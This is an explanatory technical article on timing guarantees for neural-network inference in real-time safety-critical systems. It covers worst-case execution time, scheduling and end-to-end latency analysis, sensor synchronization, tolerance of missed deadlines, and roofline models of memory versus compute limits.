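# Timing guarantees for neural-network inference in safety-critical systems: worst-case execution time, mixed-criticality scheduling and predictable memory

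## Deadlines, execution times and the chips that run neural networks

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce correct answers on time. Many of these systems now use neural networks, for example to find pedestrians in a car's camera images, guide drones and robots, and process images in medical devices. A timing guarantee for such a network is an argument, based on analysis or measurement, that its output will be ready before a deadline on every cycle, or on all but a stated fraction of cycles. The theory behind these arguments dates from the 1970s and requires knowing the longest time each program can take to run, which is hard to determine for a neural network on a modern chip. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems*, list limited memory, energy use, scheduling several networks at once and managing different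 kinds of processor among the obstacles. Engineers often claim that memory access, sensor fusion and loop timing affect how long inference (running a trained network on new data) takes more than arithmetic does. If that is right, faster multipliers do little to help a late system meet its deadlines.

At 50 km/h, a car that relies on cameras to brake for pedestrians travels 1.4 m every 100 ms. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) sets a budget of 100 ms per frame for a camera system on AMD's Kria KR260, a small low-power board. Its full network needed about 1.3 seconds per frame, so the deadline tests instead used six passes of ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, as a stand-in with a constant amount of work. The median frame took 95.5 ms, but over three runs of 100,000 frames each, 0.07% of frames were late and the slowest took 169 ms. At ten frames a second, that is a late frame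 roughly every two and a half minutes, and the car would travel 2.3 m during the slowest one.

A faster chip does not solve this by itself. Que and colleagues also timed a single pass of ResNet-50 on several platforms and divided the slowest frame by the median. The KR260 stayed within 1.5 times its median. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, reached 4.4 times, and the worst run on a datacentre GPU reached 23.6 times. At 23.6 times, a median of 5 ms means a worst frame of 118 ms. None of these ratios can be worked out from the average alone. The comparison reflects differences between set-ups more than between chips, because the datacentre GPUs sat in shared cluster nodes and used a different number format, while the KR260 had no other work.

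Lateness turns into distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write the stopping distance as

d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is speed, a the maximum deceleration and L the delay from sensing to actuation. With braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, the first term comes to 12 m, and every 100 ms of delay adds 1.4 m. At 62 mph the same delay adds 2.8 m. That is the speed up to which a 2024 US standard requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. (In April 2026 Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, described carmakers as unsure whether and when the standard would take effect.)

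Weng and Yun also had a network drive a car through two simulated towns, and added delay by holding the previous command. With up to 100 ms of delay, route completion stayed between 92% and 100%. At 200 ms it fell to between 0% and 8%, with collisions in at least 83% of runs. Some of that drop may have come from the control period, which they lengthened together with the delay, so at 200 ms the car received only five commands a second. The delay was also constant, which is a more severe fault than an occasional late frame.

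### Tasks, deadlines and jitter

Scheduling theory treats software as a set of tasks. A task is a program that runs repeatedly in response to a timer or an event, and each run is a job. A job is released when it becomes ready to run. A camera task with a period of 50 ms releases a job every 50 ms. For an event-driven task, the period is the shortest time between two releases. The deadline is the time after release by which the result must be ready. Response time is the time from release to completion, including any waiting for other tasks, while execution time excludes that waiting. A task set is schedulable if analysis shows that every job meets its deadline under stated assumptions.

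Davis (2013), in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling*, distinguishes hard deadlines, where a miss counts as a failure of the application, from soft ones, where lateness only degrades the service. Emergency braking has a hard deadline, while a dashboard map has a soft one. He adds that in practice engineers often need only assurance that misses are very improbable, which is a weaker guarantee.

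The deadline that matters for safety often covers a whole processing chain, the sequence of tasks from a sensor reading to the actuator command that depends on it. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that in Autoware, an open-source driving system, the scheduler dispatches small functions called callbacks, but limits on end-to-end delay apply to a chain of callbacks or even to the whole graph. Developers therefore have to divide the chain's deadline among its parts.

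Jitter is the variation in delay from one cycle to the next, and it can do harm even when no deadline is known to have been missed. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) covers 11,704 cars that had received a faulty software update. When one of two on-board chips came out of a low-power state, communication between them could fail, and the video networks on that chip then ran "less consistently than expected". This produced negative velocity readings when other vehicles were present, which could set off false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla knew of no crashes. The report doesn't mention a missed deadline or explain the wrong velocities. A plausible explanation is that the velocity estimate depends on the time between frames, so uneven frame timing corrupts it.

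### The longest time seen and the longest time possible

Run a task many times and the execution times spread out. The sketch below uses invented numbers for one network.

```
 |              ###
 |            #######
 |          ############
 |        ##################..........
 +-----+---------+---------+---------+----+----> ms
       5         7         9         11   12
                 median    observed  WCET WCET
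                           maximum        bound

 #  times seen in tests      .  possible, never seen
```

The observed maximum, the longest time in any test run, is 9 ms. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest the code can take on that hardware when no other task interrupts (preempts) it. Here it is 11 ms, though in a real project nobody would know the figure. The WCET bound, 12 ms, is a limit that analysis shows the WCET cannot exceed. According to Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a bound must be safe (never below the WCET) and should be tight (not far above it). Measured times generally fall short of the WCET, because testers rarely know which input and starting hardware state produce the slowest run. Wilhelm and colleagues nonetheless found that measurement was the common method in most parts of industry. Tools can instead compute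 a bound from the program and a model of the chip, and statistical methods extrapolate from measured times.

The board's starting state can change how often it misses deadlines. In the KR260 tests, a run that followed other activity on the board missed its deadline on 0.67% of frames, about ten times the rate after a clean start. The length of the test also matters. Que and colleagues found that on the Jetson Orin, the slowest frame they recorded got slower the longer they measured, and they warn that a short trace can show no misses at all.

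The input is the other source of variation in execution time. *Toward the Right Analytical Model* lists the number of objects, the density of laser-scanner points and the complexity of the scene as strong influences on execution time in driving software, and concludes that a single worst case or average is rarely useful there. Some networks avoid the problem by doing the same work on every frame. Que and colleagues compared two networks that both skip empty space. OPUS makes a constant number of queries per frame, and the standard deviation of its execution times was 1.1% of the mean. SparseOcc does an amount of work that depends on the input, and its standard deviation was 27.5% of the mean. However, SparseOcc's times did not correlate with the number of objects or with how much of the scene was occupied, so selecting crowded streets would not have identified its slow frames.

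### What is on the chip

Most of these systems run on a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that combines several kinds of processor. The processor cores run the operating system and ordinary programs. Each core has caches close to it, which are small, fast memories that the hardware fills automatically with recently used data. The main memory, DRAM, is large and much slower. An instruction finishes quickly if its data is in a cache, but has to wait if the data must come from DRAM. Whether the data is in a cache depends on what ran before. Branch prediction and other forms of speculation add to the variation, and the time for one instruction can vary by a factor of 100 or more, according to an article on timing analysis in Communications of the ACM. Designers accept this variation because most accesses are fast, which keeps the average time low, but a timing guarantee must also cover the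 slow ones.

A GPU contains many arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A neural accelerator is more specialized. It has an array of multiply-and-add units and runs a network that a compiler has translated for it in advance. Accelerators often keep their working data in a scratchpad, a small fast memory that the program fills with explicit commands, so that access times are known beforehand. On many embedded SoCs, the cores, the GPU and the accelerator share an interconnect, a memory controller and DRAM, so heavy traffic from one can delay the others.

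Such a chip runs inference one layer at a time. For each layer, the processor reads the weights (numbers learned in training) and the input activations (the previous layer's output), multiplies and sums them, and writes new activations for the next layer. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels, applied to a grid of 100×100 positions, has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. It uses each weight at all 10,000 positions, which takes about 369 million multiplications. At one byte per value, it reads 640 kB of activations and writes another 640 kB. Data that does not fit in fast memory has to be transferred to and from DRAM.

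The KR260 measurements are a first test of the claim about memory, and they clearly support it for one step of the pipeline, which gathers features from six camera images into a single map seen from above. The arithmetic in this step takes 4.7 ms, calculated from the number of clock cycles, but the step took 52.5 ms with data streaming in from DRAM. It moves only 8.4 MB per frame, but much of that is in scattered reads, which DRAM handles inefficiently. However, this step accounts for only about 4% of the 1.3 seconds spent on each frame. About 93% went to the network layers on the accelerator, and the measurements do not separate arithmetic from memory access within those layers.

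A frame also has to get to the accelerator and back out. Usually a CPU core detects the new sensor data, submits work to the GPU, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. Each step runs under an operating system that also runs other tasks. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) moved this loop onto the GPU, so that the CPU only sets it up. On a camera-to-display system at 60 frames a second, jitter in the time between light entering the camera and light leaving the display fell from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms. Jitter in the software part alone fell from 1.70 ms to 0.01 ms. The researchers work for NVIDIA and tested NVIDIA's own framework, but their baseline was strong, since it already sent camera data straight into GPU memory.

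The processor that runs a neural network determines which other software can slow it. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared inference on the CPU and GPU of the same chip while other programs loaded the CPU. At 75% load, inference on the CPU slowed from 14.5 ms to 73.7 ms, while inference on the GPU stayed near 10.6 ms. Because the load was on the CPU, the result does not cover interference from a second program on the GPU. The predictions did not change under load, so an accuracy test would have missed the fivefold slowdown on the CPU.

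### Response time when tasks share a processor

Suppose now that each task has a known bound C on its execution time and a period T, and that the processor always runs the ready task with the highest priority, interrupting others if necessary. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, set out how to find the worst-case response time R of a task. Without locks or release delays, it is

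R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

where the sum runs over all tasks j of higher priority and the brackets mean rounding up. The term ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can be released while the task under study is still unfinished, and each release costs Cⱼ. Because R stands on both sides, one solves the equation by trial: put in a value, compute a new one, and repeat until it stops changing or passes the deadline.

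Take three tasks in priority order, with (C, T) of (2, 10), (5, 20) and (12, 50) ms. The last is the network from the sketch, entered at its bound. The top task waits for nobody, so R = 2 ms. The middle one can lose 2 ms to a single job of the top task, so R = 7 ms. For the network:

| Trial R (ms) | Delay from the 10 ms task | Delay from the 20 ms task | New R (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 21 |
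| 21 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 28 |
| 28 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 28 |

The value settles at R = 28 ms, well inside the 50 ms period. Davis recounts a simpler test, based on Liu and Layland's 1973 proof that any task set using no more than 69.3% of the processor is schedulable if deadlines equal periods and shorter periods get higher priority. These three tasks use 69%, so they pass. But this test doesn't give response times, and the set would not be schedulable if the network's result were due within 25 ms.

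The equation also shows the effect of a wrong C. Using the observed maximum of 9 ms gives an R of 18 ms, while the true worst case of 11 ms gives 20 ms. If the deadline is 19 ms, an engineer who trusted the tests would approve a system that can run late. The bound of 12 ms is safe, but although it is only 1 ms above the true worst case, it raises R from 20 ms to 28 ms, because the job now runs past the 20 ms mark, when both other tasks are released again. So much effort goes into tightening bounds because a small overestimate can add this much to the predicted response time.

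The formula depends on several assumptions. One is that each task becomes ready at regular intervals. If the 10 ms task can become ready up to 3 ms late, a delay that Audsley and colleagues call release jitter, two of its jobs can fall closer together and the network's response time rises to 30 ms. Another is that the processor can interrupt the network at any moment. If the network had to finish its full 12 ms first, the highest-priority task could need 12 + 2 = 14 ms and would miss a 10 ms deadline. Each C must also remain an upper bound on execution time while other hardware is busy. On the KR260, the gathering step took at most 54.3 ms with memory otherwise idle, but up to 88.7 ms when Que and colleagues had the other three cores saturate the memory.

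### Criticality levels

Tasks that share a chip usually differ in criticality, the level of assurance a task needs given the harm its failure could cause. Safety standards define these levels. In cars, ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well a driver could still control the outcome. Functions below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management. Aviation uses Development Assurance Levels (DAL) from A to E, with A the strictest. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence, including evidence about timing. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, both ISO 26262 and the avionics software standard DO-178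 require developers to determine WCET.

Criticality differs from priority. In the example, the 2 ms task has the highest priority because its period is short, but it might only refresh a display, while the network, which has the lowest priority, helps to brake the car. If the display task overran to 4 ms, the network's worst-case response time would rise from 28 ms to 38 ms. The braking function's guarantee would then depend on the execution time of a program that nobody had to examine as carefully.

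## Setting the deadline and the tolerated number of misses

An engineer sets the deadline by working backwards from what the vehicle has to do. Solving the stopping-distance formula for the delay gives

L = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

where D is the distance at which an obstacle comes within reliable range of the sensors. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² and can recognize a stopped lorry from 65 m. Braking alone takes 56.25 m, which leaves 8.75 m, or 292 ms of travel. If the brakes need 120 ms to build up pressure, the software has 172 ms. The whole processing chain has to fit into that time.

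Small changes in physical conditions can change this budget a lot. On a damp road that allows only 7 m/s² of deceleration, braking takes 64.3 m and leaves 24 ms, which is less than the brakes alone need. A faster chip can't make up the shortfall, so the car has to drive more slowly or sense further ahead.

### Reaction time and data age

Two measures describe the delay through a chain. *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2023) defines the maximum reaction time as the longest interval from an external event to the first moment when the chain has fully processed it. The maximum data age is the longest interval from taking a sample to an actuation that still depends on it. Reaction time matters most when a lorry suddenly comes into view, while data age matters most for steering, which is continually corrected using past measurements.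 The paper proves that the two maximums are equal under almost any scheduler once data has passed through the whole chain for the first time, so one calculation gives both. The proof counts an output as in use until the next one replaces it. Some earlier work measured data age only until the output was written, which gives a smaller value.

In many systems each stage runs on its own timer and reads whatever data is newest when it starts. Say the lorry appears just after a stage with period T has read its input. The stage reads again up to T later, and then needs up to its response time R to deliver a result. By then the next stage may have just started on older data, so the new result waits again. Adding up the worst case for every stage gives

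L ≤ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

a bound that Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, credit to Davare and colleagues. For a chain of three stages:

| Stage | Period T (ms) | Response time R (ms) | T + R (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| Inference | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Control | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Whole chain | | 52 | 145 |

At 30 m/s the car covers 4.35 m in 145 ms. Adding only the response times would give 52 ms and 1.56 m, because it leaves out the 93 ms that data spends waiting for the next timer.

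The chain fits the 172 ms budget. Fusion and control use 55 ms, which leaves 117 ms for the sum of the inference period T and response time R. A 50 ms period would allow a response time of 67 ms, but each job should finish before the next one starts, so the network's deadline is 50 ms. Lengthening the period to 80 ms would save processor time but reduce the allowed response time to 37 ms, which is too short for the 40 ms network.

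Loop timing therefore adds more delay than computation in this example, as is commonly claimed, though the two are hard to separate. Halving the inference response time to 20 ms saves 20 ms directly and lets the network run every 25 ms, which saves another 25 ms. The shorter period saves more, but it requires the faster network. The other way to reduce waiting is to let each stage trigger the next. With a single 50 ms timer at the head of the chain, the delay would be 50 + 52 = 102 ms, provided the response times stay the same when the later stages start at irregular times.

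Measuring the delay with every task running for its longest execution time can underestimate the worst case, so it is not a safe substitute for the bound. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tasks on one core: a producer that runs every 2 time units, a consumer that runs every 6, and an unrelated task. With all jobs at their longest, the maximum reaction time is 8. If one job of the unrelated task finishes early, the consumer starts sooner, misses the producer's next value and does not read again for a whole period, which raises the reaction time to 12. The additive bound is 15 here, so it covers both cases. Zhu and colleagues remove the effect by fixing in advance which job reads from which, and in their experiments this cut the variation in latency by 53% to 68%.

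The bound also fails if a stage does not run once per period. ROS 2, the robotics middleware beneath Autoware, does not guarantee this by default. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its standard executor collects the callbacks that are ready, runs them all without preemption, and only then checks for new ones. It takes at most one instance of each callback per round. If a 40 ms network and a 10 ms control timer share such an executor, the timer comes due about four times while the network runs, but the control code then executes only once. Teper and colleagues modified a newer executor so that every timer releases a job each period and the most urgent job runs next, which makes the classical formulas valid. The modified executor still cannot interrupt a callback, so control would need its own thread in this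 example.

### Combining sensors that run at different rates

Fusion adds a delay that the table above leaves out. The fusion code needs data from about the same instant, but cameras often deliver 30 frames a second and laser scanners (lidars) perhaps 10 sweeps. ROS provides a message synchronizer that keeps a queue for each sensor and groups messages by timestamp, the time the sensor took the sample.

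Li, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Worst-Case Time Disparity Analysis of Message Synchronization in ROS*, reconstructed how its usual policy, ApproximateTime, chooses a group. The policy takes the oldest message in each queue and picks the latest of these as the pivot. It then searches the other queues for the messages that, together with the pivot, span the shortest time. If a message still on its way might give a closer match, the policy waits for it. Li and colleagues proved that the time disparity, the gap between the earliest and latest timestamps in a group, is at most

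max over n = 2 … N of (1/n) × (sum of the n − 1 largest T)

where N is the number of sensors and each T is the longest gap between successive samples from one sensor. For gaps of 20, 30, 60 and 75 ms, the candidates are 75/2 = 37.5, (75 + 60)/3 = 45 and (75 + 60 + 30)/4 = 41.25, so the bound is 45 ms. With two sensors it is half the longer gap. A 33 ms camera and a 100 ms lidar can therefore be 50 ms apart, and a faster camera would not improve the bound. If the lidar can lose a sweep, its longest gap is 200 ms and the bound doubles.

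When a car travels at 30 m/s, a 50 ms timing error between its sensors shifts the apparent position of a stationary object by 1.5 m. *The Syncline Model* (2022) puts a car's maximum turning rate at 17.3 degrees per second, and at that rate the same error shifts an object 50 m away sideways by about 0.75 m. *The Matter of Time* (2021) illustrates how, past a certain offset, the box that the lidar software draws around an object no longer overlaps the camera's box, and the planner may receive incorrect information. Below a critical timing error, sensor noise dominates and better synchronization gains little. Developers sometimes choose loose limits. For example, the pipeline in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) accepted any messages less than 100 ms apart.

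Waiting for the slowest sensor also lengthens the reaction time, which can be missed in ordinary logs. *Worst-Case Latency Analysis of Message Synchronization in ROS*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, gives an example in which two sensors sample every 6 and every 20 time units. An event occurs just after time 0. The fast sensor captures it at times 6, 12 and 18, but the synchronizer cannot pair these samples until the slow sensor's next message arrives at time 24. It then uses the sample from time 18 and discards the other two, and the actuator responds at time 28. The delay from the event is 28 time units, but a log that measures from the sample used would show only 10. In the three-stage chain, a lidar with a 100 ms period would raise the fusion period from 33 to 100 ms and the bound from 145 to at least 212 ms.

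The same mechanism can delay several networks that share one camera. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, ran three networks on three separate GPUs, fed them more than 4,800 images at 30 frames a second, and merged the results with a ROS message filter. The fusion delay was far longer than variation in the individual networks' timing could explain. Threads were processing stale images from the queue, a notable share of them 10 to 15 frames (a third to half a second) old. This is good evidence that fusion can add more delay than inference, although frames queue up like this only when some network cannot keep up with the camera.

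### Delay and jitter in a feedback loop

Braking needs one timely command, but steering corrects continuously, and delay harms it in a different way. If an error oscillates at frequency f and every correction arrives L seconds late, the corrections lag by

phase loss = 360 · f · L degrees

At 180 degrees of lag, a correction pushes in the same direction as the error and makes it grow. In a loop that has to correct disturbances at 1 Hz, a 145 ms delay adds 52 degrees of lag. Control engineers commonly leave a phase margin (the extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable) of 45 to 60 degrees, so this delay would use up most or all of it. If the designer allows 30 degrees for the delay, the chain has to finish within 83 ms. A chain that is fast enough for braking can be too slow for steering, and the stricter requirement sets the deadline. Running out of phase margin may also partly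 explain why Weng and Yun's simulated car tolerated 100 ms of delay but crashed at 200 ms.

Jitter makes delay harder to compensate for. A controller can offset a constant delay by predicting where the car will be when the command takes effect. But in the three-stage chain, the delay ranges from 52 to 145 ms depending on how the timers line up, even if every stage takes its full response time. At 1 Hz, the phase loss therefore varies between 19 and 52 degrees.

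Logical execution time removes one source of this variation by making each job read its input at its release and publish its output at its deadline, however early it finishes. If the deadlines equal the periods, the chain's bound becomes 2 × (33 + 50 + 10) = 186 ms, so the steadier timing adds 41 ms to the worst case. The designer can bring the bound back to 145 ms by choosing earlier publication times, such as 10, 40 and 2 ms after release. Only the average delay then increases, because a network result ready at 25 ms is still held until 40 ms. The timers can still drift relative to one another, in a pattern that repeats every 1,650 ms for these periods. Periods that divide one another, such as 50, 50 and 10 ms, make the alignment the same in every cycle. This all depends on a safe bound for the response time, since a job that is still running at its publication time has no result to publish.

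### How many misses a controller can tolerate

Many controllers can tolerate an occasional late result. A weakly hard constraint, written (m, K), allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool for checking whether a system is safe under such a constraint. It contrasts this constraint with a soft deadline, which permits any number of misses and so supports no firm guarantee.

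The behaviour of the controlled system determines m and K. Suppose a lane-keeping loop multiplies the car's offset from the lane centre by 0.9 after each on-time command and by 1.2 after each missed one. The car starts 0.2 m off centre and must stay within 0.4 m, so the offset may at most double. Three misses in a row multiply it by 1.2³ = 1.73 and four by 2.07, so m is 3. The offset must then shrink to its starting value or less before another three misses. Five on-time commands bring the factor down to 1.73 × 0.9⁵ = 1.02 and six bring it to 0.92, so the constraint is at most 3 misses in any 9 cycles. With K = 8, repeating three misses and five on-time commands would let the offset grow by 2% every eight cycles without limit.

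A real vehicle has several state variables, such as position, heading and the current command, so each factor becomes a matrix and the order of hits and misses matters. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) represents every sequence that a constraint allows as a path through an automaton, and tests whether the matrix products along every path shrink in the long run. The result depends on what the system does after a miss, such as whether it keeps the last command. If the schedule repeats and the analyst knows exactly which jobs will be late, a simpler test suffices. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) computes the longest input delay as ⌈R/T⌉ periods, where R is the response time and T is the period, and then checks the eigenvalues of the matrices for that one pattern. For example, a 120 ms response time with a 50 ms period gives a delay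 of three periods.

A stable car can still swing wide after a gust of wind, so *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) also uses the permitted number of misses to estimate how well the controller rejects a disturbance.

An average miss rate is not enough to show that a system meets its (m, K) limit. The KR260 board missed its deadline on 0.07% of frames after a clean start, far below the one in three that the lane-keeping loop tolerates. If those misses were independent, the chance of four in a row would be about 2 in 10 trillion, but memory traffic from another program can last for many frames and cause bursts of misses. The engineer has to show by analysis that no burst exceeds m, or accept a probabilistic guarantee. For example, *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* (2023) derives limits on reaction time that hold with a stated probability.

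### Models slower than the control loop

Some networks can never meet the control loop's deadline, because a single pass takes longer than a control cycle. The main example is vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many have billions of parameters, which take time to move through memory. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes π0, a model with 3 billion parameters that controls a robot needing a command every 20 ms. On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, the model takes 46 ms to process its input before it starts generating movements. The table below combines figures from that paper with those from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) and *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026).

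| Model and hardware | Latency (ms) | 20 ms cycles, rounded up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Jetson Thor on the robot (estimate) | 52.6 | 3 | Agouzoul |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, RTX 4090 | 80 | 4 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* |
| π0, distant cloud server over 4G (estimate) | 273.4 | 14 | Agouzoul |
| OpenVLA, tuned for speed, A100 | 321 | 17 | Black and colleagues |
| SmolVLA, RTX 3090 | 405 | 21 | Agouzoul |

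The two estimates are probably optimistic. The same set of estimates gives π0 31.1 ms for a complete pass on the RTX 4090, but Black and colleagues report 46 ms for the first part alone. Both papers also round the number of cycles down, but a guarantee requires rounding up. Redesigning the model can sometimes remove the problem. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) cites a controller that went from about 1.5 to more than 60 updates a second after its designers condensed many generation steps into one.

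One remedy is to split the work between two modules that run at different rates. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a large module interprets the scene at its own pace, and a smaller one computes new movements at every control step from the latest finished interpretation and the robot's current state. The robot can still react slowly despite these frequent commands. If the large module takes 300 ms and restarts as soon as it finishes, while the small one runs every 20 ms and takes 10 ms, the additive bound is 300 + 300 + 20 + 10 = 630 ms. The robot could take that long to respond to a new obstacle unless the small module also receives camera data.

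The other remedy is action chunking, in which each pass of the model produces a sequence of future commands. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with chunks of 12 commands, of which the robot executes 8, and a latency of 4 steps:

```
step         1           5           9          13       16
robot       [------ chunk 1 ------] [------ chunk 2 ------]
inference               [ chunk 2 ]             [ chunk 3 ]
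```

Inference for chunk 2 starts from the observation at step 5, so the chunk covers steps 5 to 16. By the time it is ready, its first four commands are out of date, and the robot executes the other eight. Chunk 3 has to be ready for step 17, when chunk 2 has run out. In general, if a chunk has H commands and the robot executes s of them, the latency may be at most H − s steps. Here that is four steps of 20 ms, which relaxes the deadline for inference from 20 to 80 ms, but the robot reacts more slowly. An event just after the observation at step 5 first appears in the observation at step 13 and first affects the command at step 17, 12 steps or 240 ms later.

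Successive chunks may also conflict. If one steers the robot left around an obstacle and the next steers it right, the robot jerks when it switches between them. Black and colleagues' real-time chunking freezes the commands that the robot will execute during inference and generates the rest to fit them. With it, a robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 ms. Real-time chunking did less well in Agouzoul's simulations. On a set of 40 manipulation tasks, its success rate fell from about 75% with no delay to about 20% with a delay of 20 steps, while switching chunks with no correction fell from 61% to between 10% and 12%. The tasks and the underlying model differed from those of Black and colleagues, which may explain part of the gap. A small extra network that corrects each command using the latest observation still reached about 58% at 20 steps.

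Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, so these figures do not cover an occasional slow inference pass. Real-time chunking forecasts the next delay from a record of recent delays. If a pass takes longer than forecast, the robot runs past the frozen commands before the new chunk arrives, and it can still jerk when it switches to that chunk.

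## Finding whether arithmetic or memory limits inference

When a network is too slow for its deadline, a faster chip helps only if it speeds up the part of inference that limits the speed. Adding arithmetic units helps if the existing ones are busy throughout, but if they mostly wait for data, the engineer has to raise the memory bandwidth or move fewer bytes.

### The roofline model

The roofline model tells these two cases apart using two figures for the chip and one for the program:

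attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed in operations per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from main memory. The attainable speed rises linearly with I up to the ridge point, I = P/B, and is constant beyond it. A layer whose intensity is below the ridge point is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

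For deadlines, it is more convenient to write the model as a time:

T ≥ max(W/P, Q/B)

where W is the number of operations and Q the number of bytes. This assumes that the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The result is the shortest possible time. It can rule a design out, but it can't serve as a WCET bound, because real layers take longer.

### Two layers on an embedded chip

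NVIDIA (2026) rates the Jetson T5000, the larger module in its Jetson Thor series for robots, at 517 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second and 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Its ridge point is therefore about 1,894 operations per byte. Advertised speeds are often twice as high because they count sparse operations, in which the hardware skips weights that are zero. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives only the sparse figure for 8-bit integer speed.

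A convolution with 3×3 filters and 256 input and 256 output channels on a 56×56 map performs 56 × 56 × 256 × 256 × 9 = 1.85 billion multiplications and as many additions. At one byte per value, it reads 0.80 MB of activations and 0.59 MB of weights, and writes 0.80 MB. A fully connected layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and uses each one once.

| Layer | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Shortest arithmetic time | Shortest memory time |
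|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 3.70 billion | 2.20 million | 1,685 | 7.2 µs | 8.0 µs |
| Fully connected | 33.6 million | 16.8 million | 2 | 0.06 µs | 61.5 µs |

The fully connected layer does 110 times fewer operations but takes at least 7.6 times as long, and faster arithmetic would not shorten that time.

The convolution is so close to the ridge point that the module and its settings determine whether arithmetic or memory limits it. In the T5000's 120 W mode, the arithmetic speed falls to 455 trillion operations per second and the layer becomes barely compute-bound. On the smaller T4000, which has the same bandwidth but performs 300 trillion operations per second, the layer is clearly compute-bound and needs at least 12.3 µs.

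Rated figures can also give the wrong answer about whether arithmetic or memory limits a layer. Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Pagoda*, measured both limits on the Jetson AGX Orin, an older module. They reached 164 of the rated 205 GB/s, but only 14.7 of a theoretical 42 trillion operations per second. They derived the 42 from an 8-bit rating and warn that it may be too high. If the T5000 fell short by the same fractions, its ridge point would drop to about 825, and the convolution would be limited by arithmetic and take at least 20 µs. The shortfall differs between boards. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) lists 59 GB/s measured against 102 GB/s rated for the Jetson Orin Nano. An engineer should therefore measure both limits on the actual board, with a large matrix multiplication and a memory copy.

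### One token of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some robot models produce movements the same way. Each token requires a pass through nearly all the weights. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, counted the bytes for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Its 36 layers hold 0.386 GB each, or 13.9 GB together, and most of the rest is the output layer that selects the next token. The total is 15.2 GB per token, so at 273 GB/s a token needs at least

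15.2 / 273 = 0.056 s = 56 ms

The arithmetic comes to about 15 billion operations, which a T5000 could do in less than 0.1 ms. Zhang and Ma timed the same model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with the same rated bandwidth, and measured 69 to 74 ms per token. That corresponds to 205 to 220 GB/s, or 75% to 81% of the rating, so reading memory accounts for nearly all of the time. No improvement in arithmetic speed would get this model under a 50 ms deadline. Every thousand tokens of conversation add about 1% more data to read.

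When reading a prompt, by contrast, the chip can process many tokens in one pass. A 37-token prompt took 77 ms in the same tests, hardly longer than one generated token. With two-byte weights, the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens, so on a T5000 a prompt of more than about 950 tokens should be compute-bound. However, a GPU splits large multiplications into tiles and may read the same weights several times. Zhang and Ma counted 1.6 readings at 1,024 tokens and 18.9 at 16,384 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the repeated readings lower the intensity from about 1,000 to 640 operations per byte.

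### Checking the result with a profiler

A profiler records how long each kernel (a program launched on the GPU) runs and, on some chips, how many bytes it moves. The engineer compares each layer's measured time with its two roofline limits. A time close to the higher limit means that the hardware resource that sets that limit is the bottleneck, while a time far above both limits suggests that the software is.

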